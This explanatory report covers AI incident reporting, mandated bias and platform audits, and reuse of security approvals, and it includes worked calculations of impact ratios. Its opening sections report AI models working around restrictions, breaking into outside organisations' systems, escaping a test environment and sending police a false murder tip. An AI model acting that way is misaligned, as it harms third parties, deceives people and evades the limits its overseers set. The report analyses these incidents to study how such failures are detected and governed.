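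Anthropic found the false tip after changing the third step of the chain, deciding what counts as an incident. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the company first looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins and only later for milder ones. The wider search also found several other kinds of behaviour. For example, Claude had used a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it, and had queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

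Rijo points out that the October report doesn't say how many incidents Anthropic found, how many transcripts it searched or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared. The report's four categories are useful as a list of things to look for, but readers can't use them to tell whether Claude behaves this way more often than another company's model.

#### What others could learn

Anthropic left out some details and the names of the affected organisations, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. NASA also removes names, but it tries to keep the details that another pilot would need. This is harder for Anthropic, because details that would help a university check its server could also help an attacker break into it. The public account of the police tip is still specific enough that any police force with an online form could search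 its spam folder for similar messages.

In response, the company switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also said it was changing how it trains its models.

That summer, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other organisations. According to Digital Trends, the news prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and the review found the three break-ins. This required no law or shared reporting form, but Anthropic had staff who could search the records and managers who told them to. A smaller developer might have had neither.

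### Who has to report, and when

Governments have begun to write rules for AI incidents. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, which lists 29 items that a report could contain, such as what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. Governments can choose whether to use this framework, but the other three entries in the table are laws.

| | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
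|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Whoever a government chooses | Harm, or potential harm, linked to an AI system | None | Whoever a government chooses | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, cut to 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
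| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its own model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect in January 2027 |

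EU legislators agreed the postponement in May 2026. Separately, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. Organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers) will have to tell the provider immediately if they identify a serious incident. This is the only rule in the table that uses information from deployers. California's law relies mainly on developers to report incidents, although the state must also give the public a way to report them.

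None of the three laws would have required Anthropic to report the false tip, as far as the published facts show. The tip caused no injury or damage, and the model deceived the police, not its developer. The break-ins probably fall below California's threshold too, since they caused no known deaths or injuries and were far from meeting the law's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic disclosed more than these laws require.

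High thresholds are well justified, because an emergency office that had to read about every odd form submission would soon be swamped with minor reports. But the aviation industry learns with the least harm from near misses. Airlines must notify accident investigators of a crash, and pilots may also tell NASA about a mistake that nearly caused one, through a protected, neutral channel. Neither state's law gives an engineer who sees a near miss a similar channel.

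All three deadlines also run from when the company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe that one occurred. If the tip had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have run from 28 September to 13 October. Anthropic told the police six days before that date, but it would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline covers the 72 days before discovery, and if a company never searches its transcripts, its deadline may never start. To bring detection forward, a law would have to require the search itself, for instance by making developers check a sample of their agents' internet sessions every week.

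Under these laws, the report also goes to a public authority, and Philadelphia's police would not have received it. From 2027 California must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents reported to it. The summary will inform legislators, but a year is a long time for an organisation to wait to learn of a fault in software it uses every day.

### What a common form can and can't do

Shared fields help once a report exists. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, has separate fields for a system's developer, its deployer and the people it harmed. One entry from May 2026 lists Anthropic as the alleged developer and a law firm as the alleged deployer. The alleged victims include the parties to a court case and "judicial integrity". A reader can search for all incidents involving one model, whoever used it, which would be impossible with separate newspaper accounts. The entry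 also has a "report count" of two, but such counts depend on how much attention an event attracts and do not measure how many people it hurt.

Severity is harder to standardise than names and dates. Anthropic ranked its October cases as much less severe than the break-ins. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST) placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of its own scale for loss of control. Neither judgement converts into the categories of the EU's law. US agencies similarly struggled to agree on what counts as high-impact in their AI inventory, even with a single definition.

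A new organisation can copy the incident-report fields for the system, its version and setup, the date, the developer, the deployer and the harm. It should keep them unchanged so that others can combine its reports with theirs. It has to work out for itself how its staff will notice a failure, who will investigate and who can order a change. A provider has to search transcripts to notice failures. A police force needs a named contact for providers to call, and it has to keep rejected messages long enough to find the one a caller is asking about.

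## Audits required by law

Audits follow a fixed schedule, whereas incident reporting starts when somebody notices a failure. New York City and the European Union have passed laws requiring audits of some automated systems, and researchers have since examined the resulting audits.

### What an audit needs

A restaurant inspection has all the parts of an audit. The inspector has a standard, such as a maximum fridge temperature, and collects evidence by taking readings. The inspector doesn't work for the restaurant, so has less reason to overlook a warm fridge. Diners can read the grade in the window, and the city can close a kitchen that fails.

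An AI audit, like a restaurant inspection, needs a standard, evidence, an independent auditor, someone to read the report, and a consequence. If one is missing, the others lose much of their value. A strict standard achieves little if the restaurant supplies its own readings, and a careful report changes nothing if nobody reads it. Another city can copy the standard from the law, but the evidence has to come from each organisation's own use of a system.

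### New York City's hiring law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain hiring software without a recent bias audit, which it defines as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Enforcement began in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), this was the first law in the world to make companies carry out and publish such audits of commercial products.

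The law covers software that scores or sorts applicants for a job or promotion, such as a program that grades recorded interviews. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight can reasonably conclude that the law doesn't apply.

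New York City requires employers with a covered automated employment decision tool to have it audited every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The auditor can't work for the employer or the supplier, have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But the city keeps no list of approved auditors, and a supplier may arrange the audit of its own product, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

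The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Auditors calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

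US regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test of discrimination. Local Law 144 penalises employers for not having an audit, but it sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 doesn't have to do anything about it under this law. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a different city agency handles those claims.

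### When employers share an audit

A small firm may have too few applicants to calculate a reliable ratio, so the city lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a combined audit if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool, or if it is using the tool for the first time. The guidance sets no minimum amount of data that an employer must contribute, and the employers can have hired for different kinds of jobs.

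The danger is that a large employer's results can hide a small one's:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 440 of 1,100 (40%) | 420 of 1,100 (38.2%) | 0.95 |

Employer B selects women at half the rate of men, a gap too large to be due to chance, but it can publish a pooled ratio of 0.95. In its first year using the tool, it could have published a ratio of 1.00 based only on A's data. With these selection rates, B would have to supply more than 40% of the applicants for the pooled ratio to fall below 0.8. The two employers could easily get such different results from the same software because each sets the score an applicant needs.

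Pooling employers' data can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose 100 men and 400 women apply to one employer for engineering jobs, and it selects 10% of each group. Another employer has 400 male and 100 female applicants for warehouse jobs and selects 50% of each group. Together, the employers select 42% of the men and 18% of the women, a ratio of 0.43.

The law has a further weakness for tools that score applicants. The auditor counts how many people in each group score above the sample's median, but few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.25.

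### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city has no central collection, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

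The organisations included only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. The gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because such software may only store applications and not every company hires in New York.

The earlier study, *Null Compliance*, had found just 13 separate audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Its title refers to the fact that outsiders can't tell why an employer has posted no audit. The employer may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. So employers largely decide for themselves whether they need an audit, and they don't have to publish their reasons.

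The audits that employers did publish used different kinds of data. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data and the rest didn't make the source clear. The city allows test data where there are too few real records, but sets no requirements for it. Some of the audits that used test data couldn't show how the tool treats applicants, either because the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function or because the data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

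Gerchick and colleagues also found apparently identical results in different employers' reports. Audits of tools from HireVue, a video interview supplier, seemed to share some calculations across JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. The pooling rule may well permit this, but someone rejected by one of those companies can't tell how much of the published ratio, if any, reflects that company's own decisions.

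Missing information about applicants is the most widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, often because they had chosen not to give it. The city forbids auditors to guess. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each group's selection rate:

s / (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Here n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is how many of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The lower limit is reached if all the unknown applicants belong to this group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is reached if they all belong to this group and the tool selected them all.

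Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 known women and half of the men, and 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The reported ratio for women is 0.8. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27% (40/150, if none of them were selected) to 60% (90/150, if all were). With the men's rate held at 50%, the ratio could then lie between 0.53 and 1.2. Under this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 across the audits that gave the necessary figures. The figure fell to 28% when the unknown applicants were instead divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

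Even the formula for the impact ratio produced inconsistent results. The law compares each group with the most selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Auditors differed in which groups they allowed as the comparison. An auditor who excludes a small group when choosing the comparison, but still reports that group's ratio, can get a ratio above 1, such as 1.1.

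Just over half of the audits (53%) had at least one ratio below 0.8, and the low ratios always involved race or a combination of race and sex. The earlier study, *Null Compliance*, had seemed more reassuring, with 96% of its 386 ratios above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each, so even if only 4% of ratios fall below 0.8, a typical report will have one. A company can therefore truthfully say that nearly all its ratios are above 0.8 even when one group fares badly.

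### Who checks the auditors

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of this work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

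Nobody has tested these potential violations in court, and one company may account for several. Even so, differences of opinion about borderline cases can't easily explain the gap. The comptroller found that the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The city is similarly hands-off in tracking its own AI, relying on agencies to report the tools they use, according to Route Fifty.

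Complaints could not make up for weak reviews. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. A small number of complaints therefore did not show that employers were complying. Applicants are also poorly placed to complain, because someone who receives a standard rejection rarely knows that software made the choice, let alone how it scored other people.

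The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints, written procedures, staff training and demonstrations of the tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. The advice may be right, but DCI sells bias audits and law firms sell advice on passing them, so both have a commercial reason to stress the risk. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote their paper. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the comptroller's finding of "significant enforcement gaps".

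None of this research measured whether the law changed who gets hired. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study will miss the people the bias audits were meant to protect unless it also includes rejected applicants.

### Europe's audits of social media

The EU's Digital Services Act takes nearly the opposite approach to New York's law. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit of a long list of duties but leaves most of the testing methods to the auditor. The rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but don't specify how much is enough. Each report goes to the European Commission, which can take enforcement action.

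*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audit reports on four platforms, covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and another accounting firm, KPMG, audited TikTok. The table shows what the auditors reported doing about three duties.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
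|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that users could easily find and change the setting | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked properly throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Said YouTube classified minors and adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figure | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
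| Allow no advertising that targets people by sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not choose such targeting | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

A platform could pass one of these tests and fail another. A settings button may be easy to find yet have no effect on what a user sees. Blocking the word "diabetes" doesn't stop an advertiser from reaching people whose viewing habits suggest they have it. The choice of audit firm doesn't fully explain why the tests differ, since EY tested YouTube's settings by their results and Facebook's by whether they appeared on the screen.

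KPMG, the most candid auditor, also reached the least favourable conclusions. It admitted that it lacked evidence on TikTok's recommendations and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion, reporting success without publishing an accuracy figure. A regulator that compared only the conclusions might decide that TikTok had behaved worse, when KPMG may just have applied a stricter test. However, Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing figures.

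The auditors relied on methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These methods suit a payroll system, which should work the same way next month as it does today, but a recommendation system keeps changing as it learns from users. The platforms' own explanations for their recommendations can also be unreliable. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

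They recommend adding tests with simulated users. To check whether a platform profiles minors for advertising, for example, auditors could create accounts for simulated users aged 14 to 17 and others aged 18 to 25 with the same interests, run them for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and count the advertisements that match those interests. If the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer, the auditors would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

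The idea is promising, but this version of the test is faulty. With only a few accounts, a real difference between minors and adults could fail to reach statistical significance, and the auditor would wrongly accuse the platform. A platform that profiled minors half as much as adults would pass, even though the law bans all such advertising to minors. Comparing minors with one another would be better. If minors' accounts that watch gaming videos see more gaming advertisements than those that watch fitness videos, their viewing influences the advertising. Building simulated users for each platform also takes considerable resources, and Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers often can't reproduce the results of such tests.

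### An audit that needed local knowledge

In some cases an auditor needs to know the country to choose the right comparison. Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch education agency DUO used a simple formula to decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming the grant for students living away from their parents. It gave higher scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or registered close to their parents' address. The formula affected more than 350,000 students and did not use their origin.

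In the Netherlands, students with a non-European migration background are more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents, so those factors acted as proxies for migration background, which the formula didn't contain. An auditor from abroad might have missed this, because all three factors seem relevant to the question.

DUO could not check this because it had no records of students' origin. The organisation Algorithm Audit could check it in its original audit only because Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the share of students with a migration background for each combination of education, age and distance. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

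Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reanalysed the data to test whether software could have detected the problem without those statistics. Their tool starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits whichever group varies most in how often the formula flags its members. It then checks the differences on students it set aside at the start. The tool sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three groups.

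| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 26.3% | 57.4% | 16.3% |
| Flagged as high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated share with a non-European migration background | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Typical student | At university, far from parents | In higher professional education | In vocational education, near parents |

The tool sorted students by the same three factors that the formula used to score them, so it was almost bound to find groups with different scores. The possible discrimination appears in the last numerical row, which comes from the national statistics rather than from the tool. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, say that the tool can't establish discrimination and should be a starting point for human experts. Under EU law, those experts must also decide whether the agency had a legitimate aim and used appropriate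 and necessary means, which no software can calculate.

New York's measure might have missed the problem. If the formula flagged students of every origin equally often within each group, the table implies that it flagged about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others. The impact ratio compares the rates at which people get the favourable result, which here means not being flagged. That gives 72% / 82% = 0.88, which is above four-fifths. Yet students with a non-European background were about one and a half times as likely to be flagged. These are rough estimates, but they show that an auditor who copied the ratio without considering what it measures could have cleared the formula.

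### The same questions in twelve countries

National audit offices, which check governments' spending and performance, have tried a different kind of common standard, a shared set of questions. Twelve offices, led by Israel's, examined how well prepared their governments were for AI. They published the results in *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a report from EUROSAI, the European organisation of such offices. They voted on nine topics and turned them into more than 92 yes-or-no, numerical and open-ended questions.

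Not every office could answer every question, and the number of answers fell as the questions became more specific:

| Question | Answers out of 12 |
|---|---|
| What kind of national AI strategy is there? | 12 |
| Is there a separate AI budget? | 11 |
| Must developers test public systems for bias before use? | 9 |
| Which indicators measure whether AI projects work? | 6 |
| How many AI security incidents were there in the past year? | 6 |
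| How is the AI budget divided? | 5 |

The report gives most results as percentages, which makes small numbers look more solid than they are. For example, it states that 22% of countries require bias audits before deployment, which is two out of nine. The summary says that "every country" reported a shortage of AI experts, although only nine offices answered.

Some answers use the same words to describe different things. Switzerland's strategy applies to its federal administration, while other countries' strategies are national. Some governments gave detailed performance figures for their computing capacity, while others wrote of "thousands of processor cores". Governments that broke down their AI budgets used different categories and did not consistently separate AI projects from general digital spending. The coordinators grouped open-ended answers under shared terms, which makes the answers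 easier to count but can't supply figures that governments never collected.

Other answers can be compared between countries but prove little. Five of the six governments that answered reported no AI security incidents in a year, which could reflect good security or poor detection. Seven countries reported that AI had made the public sector more productive, but only four said they had a way to assess whether their AI projects worked. So at least three of the seven reported gains without reporting a way to measure them.

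The common questions were still useful for broad comparisons. The National Audit Office of Estonia (2026) concluded that its government was at a fairly similar level to the others, and the State Audit Office of Latvia's *The public sector of Latvia faces similar challenges in implementing artificial intelligence* (2026) reports much the same about Latvia. The answers were enough to identify shared problems, such as unclear budgets and a lack of skilled staff, but not to rank the twelve.

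### Common measures and empty compliance

The case for a common measure is that a regulator can enforce it. The comptroller's staff could recheck 32 companies' audits because the law specifies what each summary must contain. Gerchick and colleagues could recognise a ratio above 1 as an error because the law defines the ratio. Nobody can correct EY's tests of YouTube and Facebook in the same way, because no rule defines the right test. A common measure also keeps costs down and makes it harder for a company to choose a lenient method.

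The main objection to requiring a fixed measure is that companies will calculate it and do nothing more. They can choose the data that give the best ratio, and some suppliers have already overstated their audit results. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even where demographic information was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. A fixed measure can also be unsuitable for a particular case, as with the Dutch formula. Solarova and colleagues want more standardised tests but accept that rigid ones would be hard to adapt to different platforms and changing algorithms.

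The New York evidence supports both sides, but most of the law's failures have little to do with its use of a common measure, the impact ratio. Employers decide whether they are covered, whose data to use and where to post the results, and until recently the city barely checked. Abolishing the impact ratio would fix none of these problems and would make them harder for researchers to detect.

The city could keep the formula and require employers to publish their own figures beside any pooled ones, calculated at the cutoff score they use to reject people. Auditors could report the range of ratios possible given the missing information. Employers could file each audit with the city before using the tool, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, so inspectors have a list to check and old results don't disappear. Employers that claim an exemption could file their reasons too. Another city that copied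 the law would also have to hire people who can read the audits and give them the power to act on a bad result.

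## Reusing one body's approval in another organisation

A good audit or test is expensive, so organisations often prefer to rely on one that somebody else has paid for. A town that wants a chatbot for its website may have the vendor's test results, a central agency's security approval and a favourable report from a neighbouring town. How far it can rely on each depends on what the other body examined and whether the town will use the same product in the same way.

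### How FedRAMP shares a security review

The US government has the longest record of reusing approvals of this kind. In 2011 it set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) for cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers rather than the customer's. Until then, ten agencies that wanted the same service might each review its security from scratch.

Under FedRAMP's traditional route, the supplier documents how it meets a standard list of security controls, 323 for a moderate-risk service. An accredited outside assessor tests the controls. An agency then reads the results and signs an authorisation to operate, in which a named official accepts the remaining risk. A second agency can read the documents in a shared library and sign its own authorisation without repeating the tests. Under a law of December 2022, the second agency must presume that the assessment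 is adequate, though it can ask for more if it shows a need. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, began in 2025. It doesn't require an agency sponsor and relies more on automated evidence.

A benefits agency that uses an approved cloud service to draft letters fully inherits some controls, such as the data centre's guards and the supplier's backups. Other controls require action from both the supplier and the agency. For example, the supplier may offer two-step login, but the agency has to switch it on. The agency alone decides which employees get accounts, closes them when people leave and chooses what data to enter. It also has to keep reading the supplier's security reports, because a service that was safe when approved may later have a serious flaw.

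The second agency's official still signs to accept the risk, and would do so with more confidence knowing why the first official accepted it. FedRAMP (2026) released rules for public preview in May under which agencies "should" share those reasons to help others reuse the work. In such rules "should" is a recommendation, so an agency can withhold its reasons.

### What reviewers found about reuse and cost

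GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that agencies' FedRAMP authorisations rose by 60% between 2019 and 2023. Some agencies admitted using cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, and OMB had still not fully acted on an earlier recommendation to monitor whether agencies used the programme. The growth suggests that agencies find a shared review useful, but it doesn't show how carefully agencies relying on an earlier review read the documents before approving a service.

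The savings are harder to establish. Estimates of authorisation costs ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*, and GAO found the actual costs unclear. Reuse must save something, since nobody repeats the assessor's tests, but without cost records the government can't tell how much, or whether suppliers recover their authorisation costs through higher prices.

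Agencies have also neglected their own share of the work. In May 2023 GAO reported on cloud security at the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and the Treasury. All four had plans for continuous monitoring but did not always carry them out. In such cases the approval has transferred without the work that was supposed to accompany it.

### Why fitness for a task is harder to inherit

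Security controls are easy to inherit when agencies depend on the same physical infrastructure. If one data centre holds the records of forty agencies, its locks protect all forty, and one inspection is enough. The standard is also the same for every agency, because a stolen password is a failure whether the service stores tax returns or weather data.

Fitness for a task, by contrast, depends on how each organisation uses the model. The benefits agency sends letters to its own claimants, under its own rules, after its own staff have checked them. Another agency may run the same model in the same data centre and find that it misstates a deadline in one letter out of fifty, because that agency has more kinds of deadline. Earlier tests of sepsis models and language models showed how much accuracy can change with the site and the setup.

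The distinction isn't absolute. A customer can leave a secure service open to the public by choosing the wrong setting, and an AI agent with access to an agency's email creates risks that inspecting the data centre wouldn't reveal. FedRAMP began to prioritise AI chat services in August 2025. The distinction matters more for them than it did for file storage, because a manager could easily take "FedRAMP authorised" to mean that the government has checked the chatbot's answers.

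OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) says agencies "must" reuse resources such as code, models and "assessments of AI performance". Its advice on buying AI only encourages agencies, where practicable, to keep testing what they have bought, including in real-world conditions, and to check that the vendor hasn't trained the system on the test data. Testing before deployment is compulsory for high-impact uses. An agency without access to the model's workings can query the service and study the answers, or send test cases to the vendor and get the results back. The second method is cheaper but lets the vendor see the test cases.

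The instructions are consistent if agencies treat another body's assessment as a reason to test less broadly. For example, an agency that knows a translation tool handles Spanish well elsewhere can concentrate on testing the medical terms in its own letters.

### Provider and deployer duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate legal duties for the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses claims for benefits.

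| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and keeps technical documentation | Assigns oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
| Instructions | States the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and the known risks | Uses the system according to the instructions |
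| Data | Trains and tests with data suited to the intended setting | Makes sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| During use | Monitors the system after sale and corrects faults | Monitors how it works, suspends use if it presents a risk, tells the provider and keeps logs for at least six months |

For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor, and AI built into regulated products goes through the checks for those products. An employer that buys hiring software will usually rely on the vendor's own declaration, backed by documents that a regulator can demand and penalties if they are false. That declaration is stronger evidence than a sales brochure, but much weaker than a FedRAMP assessment, which an outside assessor carries out.

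The deployer's duties also don't expressly require it to measure accuracy on its own cases before it starts using the system. The provider has to report accuracy for the intended purpose, and the deployer has to monitor the system in use, but a hospital or town could follow the instructions and still discover from its first few hundred decisions that the stated accuracy doesn't hold there. Good instructions would tell deployers how to run a local test, and the duty to follow them would then partly make up for the missing requirement.

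Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. AI in critical infrastructure is exempt.

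The Act allows a deployer to rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases", including one by the provider, as long as the deployer updates anything that has changed. This is sensible when two towns have the same fraud tool, the same rules and comparable residents. But the sections on oversight and complaints describe people and offices, which are most likely to differ. If the first town has three officials who answer appeals and the second has a shared mailbox, the second town can copy the list of possible harms but has to rewrite the rest.

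A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general tool for a new high-risk purpose. A company that starts ranking job applicants with a general-purpose chatbot would take on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, because the chatbot's maker would have no assessment of that use for the company to reuse.

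As of December 2026, none of these duties for high-risk systems applies. The postponement agreed in May moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 and most of its transparency rules since August 2026. The law therefore doesn't yet require vendors to give buyers proof of conformity with the high-risk rules.

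### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

In the meantime many vendors offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 that sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for managing AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide which controls it needs, audit itself, have its managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification body inspects all this, usually every year over a three-year cycle.

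The certificate shows that these procedures exist and that the inspectors found them in use within a stated scope, but not that any particular system is accurate. A firm could test its hiring software on schedule, record that it performs poorly for older applicants, have a manager accept the risk and still keep its certificate. The scope may also leave out the product a customer wants to buy, or the office that built it.

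Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Eighteen months later one of its models sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. This is compatible with the certificate, because a management system is supposed to make a company look for failures and respond to them, which Anthropic did, though slowly. A customer can reasonably conclude from a certificate that the vendor will have someone to call and a procedure for what happens next. A customer who wants evidence that the product works has to ask for test results and read how the vendor got them.

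The certificate covers an organisation, so it also doesn't replace the EU's conformity assessment, which covers a system. A customer can't inherit its vendor's certificate either. If a town buys from a certified vendor, the certificate has no effect on the town's own procedures for complaints and staff training.

### What US contracts now make vendors supply

A buyer can also write its demands for information into the contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, issued a standard AI clause in September 2026 after two rounds of public comment. Because GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing purchasing rules, the clause took effect on 19 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts at their discretion (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

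The clause covers purchases of products, such as chatbots, agents and document tools, in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. The table takes the clause's main information duties from Will, Will's follow-up article *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), and Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), a blog post that recommends the clause's structure to private buyers.

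| What the vendor supplies | When | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a material change that worsens bias, performance or truthfulness, or weakens safeguards, with its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and the harm found | Within 7 days of identifying the change | Can arrive after the change |
| Access to a replacement model while the old one still runs, with documentation | For at least 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | "Reasonable efforts" |
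| Notice that another company is withdrawing the underlying model | Within 5 business days of hearing about it | Only "best efforts" to give access to the successor |
| A summary of an agent's recorded steps, its sources and how it chose between models | Through a documented software interface | Only what the system records |
| Documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles" | On request | The clause no longer lists the principles |

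Vendors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. If meeting a requirement depends on how the customer sets up the model, vendors must supply the guidance, documentation and technical means to meet it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This last duty covers the customer's setup, which is the part of a system that an agency can't inherit from anyone.

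The government can run its own automated tests and suspend use of the model at any time. Zava explains that an agency can run these tests on the system as configured for its users, and advises buyers to try this during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy of the model wouldn't show how the real service behaves. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she doesn't know exactly what that phrase means, and that an agency could use it to reject a vendor whose content it dislikes.

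The right to try a replacement first is probably the most valuable part of the clause for local testing. Zava writes, "Without your own suite, an evaluation window is just a countdown." An agency that has kept 200 labelled letters could run them through the new model in an afternoon. Checking the people who review the letters takes longer. If the agency plants two known mistakes in their work each day, it needs 25 working days, or five weeks, to reach fifty, but the window for a major version may close after 30 days.

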